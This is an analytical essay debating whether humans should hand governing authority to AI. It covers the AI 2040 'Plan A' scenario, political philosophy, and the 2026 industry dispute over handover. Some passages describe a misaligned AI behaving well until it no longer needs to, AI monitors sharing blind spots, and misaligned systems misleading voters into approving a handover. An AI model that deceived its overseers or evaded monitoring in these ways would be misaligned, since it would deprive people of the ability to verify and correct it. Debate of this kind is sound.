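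Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, including control of nuclear weapons. People keep the policy layer, so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. If one of them attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI would refuse. The arrangement closely resembles a Kemalist AI, except that this guardian might keep the role permanently. There would also be less reason to hurry after the handover. Alexander would give the AI systems until 2100 to make superintelligence safe if they judged that they needed that long.

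Supporters of Plan A acknowledge that it is risky. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. If it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because every alternative looks worse to him. If alignment remained unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue.

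### A consultant's objections

The AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticise drafts of the scenario, and asked the consultant to publish any remaining objections when it came out. The consultant's main objection is that Plan A is an optimistic forecast, halfway between a prediction and a recommendation, so readers can't always tell whether the authors want something to happen or included it only for realism. The most important example is the handover, which the authors might consider the best possible outcome or only the best one that seems politically achievable.

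The consultant would prefer a far slower handover. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and they hand over authority in 2040. Even if experts were confident by then, most people would not have had time to understand the change and agree to it. A coordinated handover would also seem to need international regulators to run it, whereas the citizens of each country could decide for themselves how much influence AI should have there. The consultant advised removing every date after the agreement, because nobody can predict how quickly alignment research will advance or how citizens will vote.

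The consultant also questions the reasons for urgency. The consultant expects AI to cause so much political conflict inside the United States and China that both governments become cautious, and worries that calling the situation a race makes one more likely. The consultant also doubts that AI will gain power as suddenly as the scenario assumes, because by mid-2026 it had changed the world much less than people would once have expected from its test scores. Kokotajlo replied that the team had not accepted the idea of a sudden rise uncritically, and that using AI to speed up AI research was already a major effect on the world.

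Kokotajlo may well be right about the speed, as AI systems have proved major theorems in the months since that exchange. But the objection about consent gets stronger the faster AI improves, because people have less time to work out what they are agreeing to.

### The argument in four premises

The case for handover rests on four premises:

1. Government is only a service, so whoever provides it best should run it.
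2. An aligned AI would govern better than people do.
3. People can verify that the AI is aligned before they hand over authority.
4. People consent to the transfer.

Someone who accepted all four would have little reason left to refuse.

### Whether government is only a service

People do judge governments by results, but many would reject rule by a benevolent foreign power even if it governed competently. Theories of legitimacy try to explain why that refusal might be justified. The service view also has a problem for people who care only about results, because customers want to be able to change providers. Even a patient who chooses the best surgeon in the country would be foolish to promise never to see another. The view of government as a service therefore gives much more support to an AI president whom voters can dismiss than to an AI night watchman or god whom they cannot.

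Supporters of this view have a good reply, which is that some services are useless if the user can cancel them at any time. For example, a safeguard against coups won't work if the plotters can switch it off. This justifies giving an AI some power that no leader can take back alone, but that power would have to be narrow, and keeping it narrow might be hard.

Suppose an earthquake destroys thousands of polling stations and the president postpones an election by six months. This could be sensible policy or the beginning of a coup. If the AI decides which it is, it has final authority over elections, even though elections seem to belong to the policy layer. Judges settle such questions now, but people can replace judges and amend constitutions. Under Plan A, people would run the policy layer only within limits that the AI interpreted.

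### Whether an AI would govern better

AI systems already outdo most experts at many kinds of intellectual work, and some of this ability is probably useful in government. But there is no agreed way to check whether a country should have lower taxes or longer parental leave, as there is for checking a mathematical proof. To say that an AI governs better, people need a standard of good government, and they disagree about what it should be. Whether an AI could know enough to plan an economy is a separate question.

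One member of the *AI 2040* team thinks that AI systems might be good enough at philosophy to settle nearly all the questions that remain after a handover, but concedes that making them this good may be very difficult and might not happen by default. This concession is important because a system that was brilliant at engineering but mediocre at ethics could be a very dangerous ruler.

The premise is much easier to defend for the sovereignty layer alone. Nearly everyone agrees that leaders shouldn't launch nuclear weapons for no reason, so an AI that merely refused to do so would meet a standard most people share. Plan A is more convincing than "God" largely because it requires the AI to be better than people in far fewer ways.

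### Whether people can verify alignment

Kokotajlo's own explanation of why alignment is hard, that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, also explains why it is hard to verify. A capable misaligned AI might realise this and behave well until it no longer needed to. A perfect record would then be consistent with both a trustworthy system and a patient, untrustworthy one, and the difference would appear only after the handover. A self-driving car might have rare faults, but it doesn't change its behaviour to hide them from a regulator.

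Plan A would use the contained AI researchers to get around this. Alexander hopes that, at best, they would replace today's systems with more mathematical ones and prove that the new systems were aligned, or at least corrigible, meaning that they would accept correction. Such a proof would be far better evidence than a test, but it could only show that a system meets a written specification, so people would still have to correctly write down what they value.

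Corrigibility may be easier to specify, but it conflicts with the job of guarding nuclear missiles, because the AI has to refuse a president who is attempting a coup. If it accepts correction from whoever is in office, the president can change it so that it obeys, but if it refuses, people can't fully correct it. The designers would need a system that could tell legitimate corrections from illegitimate ones, and they would have to verify that judgement too.

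AI systems that behave well alone might also behave badly together. This would matter most for the part of Plan A in which they monitor one another. Suppose ten AI monitors each miss 10% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss only one violation in ten billion. If the others copy one monitor's mistakes, all ten could miss nearly one in ten. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal this problem.

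Plan A offers some protection because its monitors would come from different companies and countries, so they might be less likely to make the same mistakes. Even so, showing that a group of AI systems deserves authority requires testing the group.

### Whether people would consent

Williams (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public. But people who had seen AI cure several diseases and pay them a generous income might come to trust it with more, so it would be unreasonable to treat opinion in 2026 as ruling out handover permanently.

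It is less clear who would get to consent. In Plan A, the United States and China make the main decisions about AI. Other countries join as observers without a real vote, and they receive access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Unless this changed before 2040, most of the world's people would live with the results of a handover their governments had not approved.

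Meaningful consent also depends on being able to verify that the AI systems are aligned. Plan A relies on AI forecasters to help voters and politicians see which policies will work, so by 2040 people would probably be asking AI systems whether to hand power to AI systems. If the systems were aligned, their advice would be honest and the public's agreement would be meaningful, but misaligned systems might win the vote by a large margin by misleading people. A referendum could therefore show that people wanted a handover without showing whether they had been misled.

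By then, people might also have little power to refuse. If only 8% of Americans had paid work, a general strike against the handover would involve very few workers. The plan is meant to preserve people's influence in other ways, by spreading AI among many competing companies and requiring them to disclose the values they put into their systems. These measures would help, but nobody has tried them in a country where most adults have no job and so cannot strike.

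Finally, people who consent to something can usually change their minds. Kokotajlo lists reversibility among the plan's four founding principles. If the agreement collapsed, for example, countries would destroy the data centres they had built since it began. The handover itself could not be reversed in a similar way. People born in 2050 would inherit their parents' decision and might have no means of reversing it.

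### The lack of a better plan

Some people who reject handover still take it seriously because they can't find a better plan. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every suggested alternative, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. Leaders of AI laboratories have disavowed handover, but Mowshowitz thinks they offer only vague talk of democracy in its place.

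This changes what handoverists need to prove. If superintelligence is coming anyway and people can't keep control of it for long, handing authority to the most trustworthy AI available could be the least bad choice, even if its alignment were uncertain and many people objected. Both conditions are disputed. Plan A itself assumes that governments can hold AI below superintelligence for years, and they could keep looking for a better plan during that time.

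## The view that people should keep authority even if AI decides better

A person could believe that an aligned AI would govern better than any parliament and still not want it to govern. People who take this position care who makes a decision as well as how good it is. They can still ask an AI for advice, but they refuse to make the advice binding.

The philosophical arguments for this position are mostly about kings and experts, and some are much older than AI. To see how they apply, imagine a benevolent AI rules a country with an eroding coast. Instead of building a sea wall for a village of 300 people, it rehouses them inland and spends the money on hospitals, which save far more lives than the wall would have. The villagers object, and the AI overrules them. If the AI was right about the hospitals, it isn't obvious what it did wrong.

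### Mill and the good despot

In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. Mill granted the despot every advantage, including an almost superhuman ability to keep track of every branch of government, but argued that the result would be "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

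Mill thought that few people will take the trouble to think about public questions when their thinking can't change anything. He thought they will also care less about their country, because people come to care about it by doing things for it. Jurors have to weigh interests that are not their own, and Mill regarded this as an education that no amount of good government could replace. In the village, the loss would be gradual. The residents might fight hard over the sea wall and lose, but after a few such defeats they would probably stop holding meetings.

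Handoverists answer that an aligned AI would let people run their own affairs as far as they wanted to. Mill considered a despot of this kind, who allows a free press and open debate. Sooner or later the public will form an opinion that the despot doesn't share. If the despot always gives way, the public is in charge. If not, people's opinions have no effect when they disagree with the despot. The same is true of an AI. If it yields whenever the public insists, people have not handed over final authority.

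A better reply is that politics does little to develop most citizens. They vote every few years and do little else, and they might develop more by running a theatre or raising children than by arguing about drainage. Mill's claim is partly a prediction about psychology, and it could be wrong. But a government couldn't easily keep the educational benefits of politics if citizens' decisions had no effect. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that people learn from taking part in politics only if they believe they are doing it for some other purpose. A village debate that the AI arranged to keep residents' minds active would lack such a purpose, because no one would act on the outcome.

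Mill also made exceptions that supporters of handing authority to AI can use. He accepted temporary dictatorship in extreme emergencies, and he defended despotism over peoples he considered unready to govern themselves, including those under British rule in India. Supporters of a handover might argue that everyone is unready compared with a superintelligence. But Mill justified such despotism on the grounds that it would train its subjects to do without it, so an AI that ruled on those terms would have to prepare people to take over from it.

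### Whether knowing best gives a right to rule

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) is about legitimacy, meaning what makes a decision rightly binding on people who disagree with it. Estlund breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims: political questions have better and worse answers, some people know the answers better than others, and those people should therefore be in charge. He accepts the first two but rejects the third, because being correct does not in itself give someone the right to rule.

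Outside politics, it is common sense that knowing what is best for someone doesn't give you the right to decide for them. A dietitian may know exactly what a neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle the dietitian to control his food. Similarly, if an AI knows more than villagers do about coasts and hospitals, they have an excellent reason to listen when it advises them to move, but its knowledge alone doesn't oblige them to go.

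Estlund thinks nobody may rule others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Even if some people are wiser than others, reasonable people disagree about who they are, so rule by experts fails this test. Democracy can pass, because it gives nobody authority on the grounds of being wiser, and it still tends to produce better decisions than chance would. Estlund cares about the quality of decisions because, if only fairness mattered, a country could settle its laws by tossing a coin.

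Thirty years of successful government by an AI might put its superiority beyond reasonable dispute, as has already happened with computers in chess. This objection to keeping people in authority is strong for predictions but weaker for the decision about the sea wall, because no forecast can determine how many hospital beds it is worth giving up to let 300 people stay in the place where their parents are buried.

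Estlund's own theory contains a stronger reply. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured, and the passenger refuses. Estlund thinks the passenger must obey anyway, because it would be wrong not to accept the attendant's authority. A supporter of handing authority to AI could say that it would be equally wrong to refuse the authority of an AI that reliably prevented nuclear war. This may be the best philosophical argument for a narrow handover, but the flight attendant's authority ends with the emergency. Because the danger of nuclear war has no obvious end, an AI given authority for this reason might keep it forever.

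### Brennan's case for rule by the competent

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan avoids Estlund's objection by arguing that incompetent people have no right to rule others, which doesn't require him to show that competent people have a right to rule. If jurors had ignored the evidence in a murder trial, few people would think the defendant should go to prison on their verdict. Like jurors, voters impose their decisions on other people by force. Most voters know little about politics, and since one vote almost never changes a result, they have little reason to learn.

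Brennan values democracy only as a means to good results, and would replace it if another system worked better. One of Brennan's proposals is to give extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. Mill also wanted extra votes for the educated, so the two differ less about equality than one might expect.

Another proposal comes close to government by computer. Officials would ask citizens what they want, record details such as age and income, and give them a short quiz on political facts. Statisticians would then estimate what the same population would want if everybody had scored full marks. If 60% of poorly informed farmers support a sea wall but only 30% of well-informed farmers do, the calculation would put farmers' support at 30%. An AI with detailed information about each citizen could make far finer estimates, although somebody would still have to decide which facts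 belonged in the quiz.

Brennan was writing about voters, and his jury argument needs an extra step to apply to AI. A defendant has a right to a competent jury, but not to the best possible one. By the same reasoning, citizens have a right to competent government, but can't demand a superintelligent one merely because it would be better. The jury argument therefore supports rule by AI only where human government is so bad that it violates people's rights. Brennan's other argument, that countries should use whichever system gives the best results, has no such limit. Someone who accepts it has little reason to prefer human government once an AI has been shown to govern better, apart from the difficulty of agreeing what the best results are.

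### Freedom under a kind ruler

Philip Pettit's objection applies however well the AI rules. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as not being dominated, which means that nobody has power they could use against a person as they please. A slave whose kind master lets them do whatever they like is still a slave, because they can do it only while the master allows it. Pettit thinks a person who depends on someone else's goodwill is unfree even if the goodwill never runs out.

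Under the benevolent AI, the villagers might keep their chapel, pub and summer regatta, though only with the AI's permission. Better alignment would make the AI less likely to withdraw that permission, but it would not give the villagers any control over whether it did.

People who favour handing authority to AI can reply that an aligned AI isn't a master, because its power isn't arbitrary. In 1997 Pettit called power arbitrary when nothing forced it to follow the interests and ideas of the people it affected. Engineers who solved alignment would have built such a constraint into the AI. But in *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit put more weight on whether people control the power, and a constraint that engineers installed before those people were born would not obviously count as their control.

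An example in the later book suggests a compromise. Someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks for it back only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over at midnight, the friend interferes with the drinker but doesn't dominate them, because the drinker set the terms and can end the arrangement tomorrow. A country could treat an AI guardian the same way. The AI could block a president's order immediately, but the public could remove the AI by voting to do so twice, a year apart, which is longer than people plotting a coup could wait.

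Under a revocable delegation, people would give a decision to an AI but keep the practical ability to take it back. This answers much of the worry that a safeguard against coups is useless if the plotters can cancel it. The analogy with a drinker who gives a friend the car keys is weak because those two are roughly equally strong, whereas a superintelligence that controlled the army would have to give up its post voluntarily. The right to dismiss it would therefore be only as reliable as its alignment.

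### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies Estlund's argument to public decisions that depend on algorithms. "Algocracy" is Danaher's word for a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in such decisions. One concern is that organisations collect the data these algorithms use without people's knowledge or real consent. The other, more important here, is opacity. If citizens can't understand how a decision is reached, they can't take part in making it or challenge it, even if it is a good decision.

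Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits. Or they could accommodate algorithms by putting human reviewers in charge of them, improving people's own mental abilities or giving individuals algorithms to work with. Danaher doubts that either response would succeed without sacrificing other things people value. The villagers' case shows why review is hard. They could appeal to a panel of engineers, but if even the best engineers in the country can't understand the AI's model of the coastline, the panel can only ask the AI to explain it again.

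The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear for society as a whole. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his prediction that in five, ten or 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

Most people already don't understand many of the decisions that affect them. Few patients can follow the chemistry of a drug their government has approved, and few borrowers know how a central bank sets interest rates. A patient, honest AI might explain its decisions better than any ministry does. But outside economists can check a central bank's reasoning and tell the public when it looks wrong. If no person could check the AI, the public would have to rely on other AI systems to do it.

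Opacity also matters less when people can judge the results. The villagers can see whether the hospitals opened even if they can't verify the model of the coastline. Danaher's argument is strongest for decisions whose results come too late or are too hard to interpret, such as how to divide research money among theories that only AI systems understand.

Pettit and Estlund could probably accept an AI official whom voters appoint and can dismiss. Mill would have more doubts, since people can become passive even under an official they can remove. All three have much stronger reasons to reject a permanent handover, such as the arrangement Scott Alexander calls "God".

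### The dispute of November 2026

These questions became a public argument among AI companies in late 2026. Teslo's essay, published on 11 November, begins with a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. This person did not want an AI to rule humanity permanently, but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI. Teslo is a critic of that view and had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay.

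Dean Ball, who leads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, calls the resignation Teslo described the "silent consensus". In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, Ball notes that the views are his own. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he told the audience people in the industry expect AI to take control of companies and governments because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good. Ball despises this attitude and wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities.

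Ball also thinks the believers have misjudged the speed of change. If someone had described the AI of 2026 to them five or ten years earlier, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But Ball conceded that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go. His confidence therefore rests partly on a forecast about competition, whereas Pettit's argument would hold however well the AI companies did.

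The dispute reached the news on 25 November with Mills's (2026) Axios article, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

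Amodei answered the same day in a post that Castro quotes, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that society should not trade away its legitimacy or self-determination to become safer or more efficient. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-government. This is close to Estlund's position. Axios stood by its report.

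The post also distinguished governing people from completing tasks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thinks greater autonomy is clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives, but that it might make sense to slow or stop in others, for example to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI on its own.

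### What Amodei had said before

In earlier remarks that Mills collected, Amodei told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. But he also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions. Together, the remarks suggest that he would divide decisions between people and AI but has not said exactly which decisions each would make.

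The other remarks are less direct. In November 2024, Amodei predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order people around. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using values derived from human ones. In February 2026, Amodei said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Critics can reasonably find these remarks worrying, but none amounts to saying that an AI should have final authority over society.

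The most striking evidence against Anthropic is a slide, revealed during litigation, that describes the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that the company fully approved it or that Amodei wrote it. He considers the denial consistent with everything he knows of Amodei's public record, and calls the Axios framing uncharitable. He also notes that people already give AI some power to decide whenever they let it write code.

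Williams disagrees, arguing that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the post did not address Amodei's earlier remarks on the topic. The record supports a narrower conclusion than Williams's. Amodei wants AI to make some life-and-death decisions but has rejected government by AI. The claim about what Anthropic's staff believe rests mainly on anonymous sources.

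In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that building machines to replace people is itself undemocratic, because nobody voted for it and nobody would if they had the chance. This criticism doesn't depend on what Amodei secretly wants, so a denial does less to answer it. It applies equally to OpenAI and every other company trying to build such machines.

Mills quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, as saying that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Castro reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of product as everyone else, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. Elon Musk, by contrast,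 expects people to become something like pet Labradors. All these companies compete for customers and political support, so what their leaders say about human control is weak evidence of what they will do.

### Public opinion

About eight in ten US adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the US government to make sure AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed.

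Blue Rose Research polled slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies would regard as success (Teslo, 2026, *Building an unpopular world*). Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The remaining 41% did not necessarily favour it, as some may have been unsure. On a question about a world without work, 65% were opposed, 20% were in favour and the rest were unsure.

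The answers seem to depend on the wording. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. The questions about who should rule also concern AI in charge of everything, which someone could reject while still accepting an AI that only blocked an unprovoked nuclear strike.

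Even so, the polls matter to the argument about legitimacy, because a handover that most people oppose would be hard to justify on any theory that requires consent. Estlund's test differs from a poll in that a single reasonable objection could defeat a claim to rule, but unreasonable objections could not, however many people raised them.

### Commitments to human control

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

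OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the basis for a limit. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower numbers are better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could also respond to such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. A model might then become much better at designing weapons, for example, without becoming better at predicting text.

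Amodei has offered a different limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the number Häggström uses as an illustration, the waits would total just 84 days. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, which seems fair, though the step is very small.

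In a speech that the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

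Despite their rivalry, the United States and China have moved closer to agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

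People can easily agree to human control while nobody has defined it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI is "involved" in the decision, and so is a general who spends a week questioning it. Whether such oversight works is an empirical question, but a commitment that allows both arrangements won't do much to make oversight effective. Mowshowitz describes a more concrete proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Companies would report to the government how much of their own AI research they have automated, so that officials could see a handover developing inside the laboratories.

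### Whether human control could last

The hardest objection to this position is that people may be unable to keep authority. Mowshowitz also dislikes handing authority to AI but sees no stable alternative except not building superintelligence.

Competition is the main reason to think he may be right. A country that stops to debate its AI's advice could lose out to a rival that lets its AI act at once, as in the argument about gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who observes that organisations give more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals were.

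Rival countries could sign a treaty to keep people in charge, but it would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors couldn't easily tell a cabinet that thinks for itself from one that approves whatever the AI recommends, since both hold meetings and sign documents. An agreement not to build superintelligence would at least give inspectors something physical to check, such as the number of chips and the amount of electricity a data centre uses.

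The computer scientist Boaz Barak's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is more hopeful. People would use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems, and would keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. The aligned systems would use their lead to keep the others too weak to endanger the world. People could then stay in control without understanding everything the systems did, much as a government relies on a loyal police force that knows more about crime than ministers do.

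Barak accepts that on the present path people would fail and quickly lose control. The plan also needs a cap on how fast AI advances. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers and their AI monitors need three months to learn how to watch a new model properly. If a more capable model arrives once a year, they have nine months of proper monitoring before the next one, but if one arrives every month, they are always about three models behind. Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement such a cap, and Mowshowitz concludes from this that there is still no real plan.

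Mowshowitz is right that a piece is missing, but his own alternative lacks it too. Governments that wanted to prevent superintelligence would also have to decide where the line was, detect anyone who crossed it and stop them. Altman and Brockman's limits are an attempt at this, but the measure is doubtful and there is no enforcement. The chip controls in *AI 2040* are more detailed, although that plan ends in a partial handover. Governments that couldn't enforce a cap couldn't enforce a ban either, and an enforced cap would give them time to find out whether Barak's monitoring worked before deciding whether to go further.

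The objection also supports handover less than it may seem to. If Mowshowitz is right, someone persuaded by Pettit has reason to oppose building an AI ruler rather than to start trusting one, and to accept the consequences, which could include cures that arrive decades late or never. Handover becomes the better choice for them only if superintelligence is coming whatever they do.

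## The view that AI will not displace human judgement on this scale

Kulveit, Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about what people should do, but all three expect very capable AI to gain control of institutions fairly easily unless something stops it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, do not expect this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

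Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they expect it to keep improving and to have profound effects. They use the word to reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species whose abilities determine everyone else's future. They also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

### From invention to everyday use

A new AI method makes no difference to a hospital or a tax office until somebody turns it into a product and staff start using it. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework has four stages: invention (developing new methods), innovation (developing products), adoption (deciding to use them) and adaptation (changing organisations and laws to suit the technology). Narayanan described these stages in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul.

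Innovation takes time because a model that does well on tests may still be bad at a job. One of the essay's examples is software from the company Epic that warned hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of little use.

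Narayanan's team has tried to measure this problem in AI agents. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could give it those and leave the rest to people. Or it might fail unpredictably at 30% of tasks, so someone would have to check everything. The standard tests the team examined gave both kinds of agent the same score. Narayanan reported that among models three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

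People can also have access to a product without using it. ChatGPT's "thinking" models reason at length before they answer, but almost a year after their release fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but that included using it to transcribe notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

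Adaptation is the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left the rest of the building alone, which did not work well. The large gains came once they realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. This took about 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring. Narayanan said in July 2026 that the equivalent change had not really begun even in software, where people adopted AI early.

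A faster model does little to shorten some of these delays. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

Much of a job may also lie outside the part that AI speeds up. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver something they can maintain and answer for. Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of the work to begin with. On that estimate, the whole job would still take 70% as long if AI made coding ten times faster, and two-thirds as long if the code appeared instantly.

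That calculation assumes that AI can't also do the deciding and delivering. The comparison with electricity has a similar weakness, because an AI system can help plan a reorganisation, rewrite the old software and teach the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The history is good evidence that organisations change slowly when people have to make all the changes, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that can make some of them itself.

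### Tasks with little room above human performance

Computers play chess far better than people because they can examine so many more positions. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like this. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

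They argue that some uncertainty in forecasting is irreducible. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could find out. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and score 0.21 on average over many such elections. A good team that said 65% would average 0.2125. An AI could improve on the team's average by only 0.0025, however intelligent it was.

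It is hard to know how much anyone could find out about an election in advance. If an AI noticed a pattern in local spending that every human team had missed, it might correctly put a candidate's chance of winning at 95%, showing that much of the error in the human forecasts was reducible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data and training improve forecasts, but they claim that skilled people with ordinary tools can already extract almost everything useful from the data. For elections, this is a conjecture. Narayanan's comparison with weather is stronger, because chaos theory gives a reason why nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead.

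Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the savanna did not select for the best possible performance in forecasting contests. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that biology isn't what limits people at most tasks. A modern forecaster does far better than a prehistoric one because of polling, statistics and computers, and AI is one more such tool. They therefore compare AI working alone with people who use AI, and expect progress in AI to help both.

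This comparison may overstate how much people contribute. In chess, a strong player with a computer could for a time beat the computer alone, but as the programs improved, the player had less and less to add. Similarly, a person who merely approves an AI's forecast adds delay without making it more accurate. To improve the forecast, the person has to contribute something the AI lacks.

### People as the ones who steer

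Narayanan expects knowledge workers to spend less time producing things and more time choosing goals and judging results. Narayanan compares this to the change from rowing boats to ships with engines. When all boats were rowing boats, the people who moved the boat also steered it. Engines took over the rowing, but a modern ship may need dozens of specialists to decide where it goes and how. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and it is much harder to check whether the program was worth writing.

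Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains in a summary of their essay. An AI might be able to run a bank well, but it can't move money until somebody gives it access to the accounts. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, takes its title from this idea. In their 2025 guide, he and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard.

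The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI should not also take over the work of directing AI. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task, including managing AI systems, and train the next model on the recordings. For theahura, the whole dispute is about whether AI will eventually do everything people can. But people may not allow AI to do everything it can. A bank, for example, might refuse to let a competent AI approve loans. Still, the argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks people will keep the work of directing AI simply because it is more senior.

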